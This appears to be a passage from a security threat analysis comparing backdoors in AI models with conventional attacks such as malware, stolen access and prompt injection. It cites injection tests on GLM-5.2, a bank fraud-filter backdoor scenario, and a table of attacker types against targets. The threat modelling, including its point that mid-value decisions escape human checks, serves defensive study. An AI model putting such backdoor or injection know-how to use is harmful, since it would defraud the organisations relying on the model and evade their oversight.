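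For most criminals, buying access from a broker or using prompt injection is still a cheaper way into the same machine than a backdoor. That could change as models get better at resisting injected instructions. CAISI tried 31 public injection attacks on GLM-5.2, and the best of them never hijacked the model in its tests, though attacks developed specifically for the model did better. If injection stops working and access through stolen passwords becomes rarer, attackers will have fewer cheap alternatives to a backdoor, even if backdoors are no easier to deliver than today.

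### High-value automated decisions

A backdoor in a model that approves payments, loans or access to a building can benefit an attacker who never runs code on the target's systems. This suits an attacker who is allowed to submit inputs and can receive the benefit, such as a dishonest customer of a bank with a fraud filter.

He still has to get the backdoor into the filter. That makes more sense if he works for the filter's supplier than if he has to break into the bank, because once inside he could change the settings instead. A backdoor is also more useful if the bank closely monitors changes to its settings but rarely checks individual approvals.

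High value can also make a backdoor less useful, because people are more likely to check large transactions. A bank may let a model approve a $500 payment but ask two people to approve one for $5 million. Backdoors are most useful for decisions in between, which involve enough money to be worth stealing but are too numerous for people to check.

### Actors against targets

The table assumes the attacker has already decided to attack, and gives the more likely method and the reason for it. "Conventional" includes theft by insiders and malicious code from a supplier. The insider can edit the supplier's final weights, and the developer supplies a model that customers run themselves.

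| Attacker | Widely reused model | Model in a closed network | Coding or administration agent | High-value automated decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | Conventional: malware in the model file pays sooner | Neither: he can't collect | Conventional: access is cheap to buy | Conventional: a changed setting works every time |
| Insider | Conventional: he can sell stolen weights or secrets | Backdoor: his employer delivers it for him | Backdoor: colleagues can read code but not weights | Backdoor: a false approval looks like a mistake |
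| State agency | Conventional: theft and reading yield more information | Backdoor: it may have no other way in | Conventional: it can reach a chosen target sooner | Backdoor for military decisions: one error may be enough |
| Developer | Backdoor: it may supply nothing except weights | Backdoor: it needs no later contact | Conventional if it also supplies the software: updates are easier to aim | Backdoor: it can't replace answers on the customer's machines |
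| Host | Conventional: it can already read requests and change answers | Neither: its service can't reach the network | Conventional: it can insert a command into the agent's replies | Conventional: an ordinary program can change the decision |
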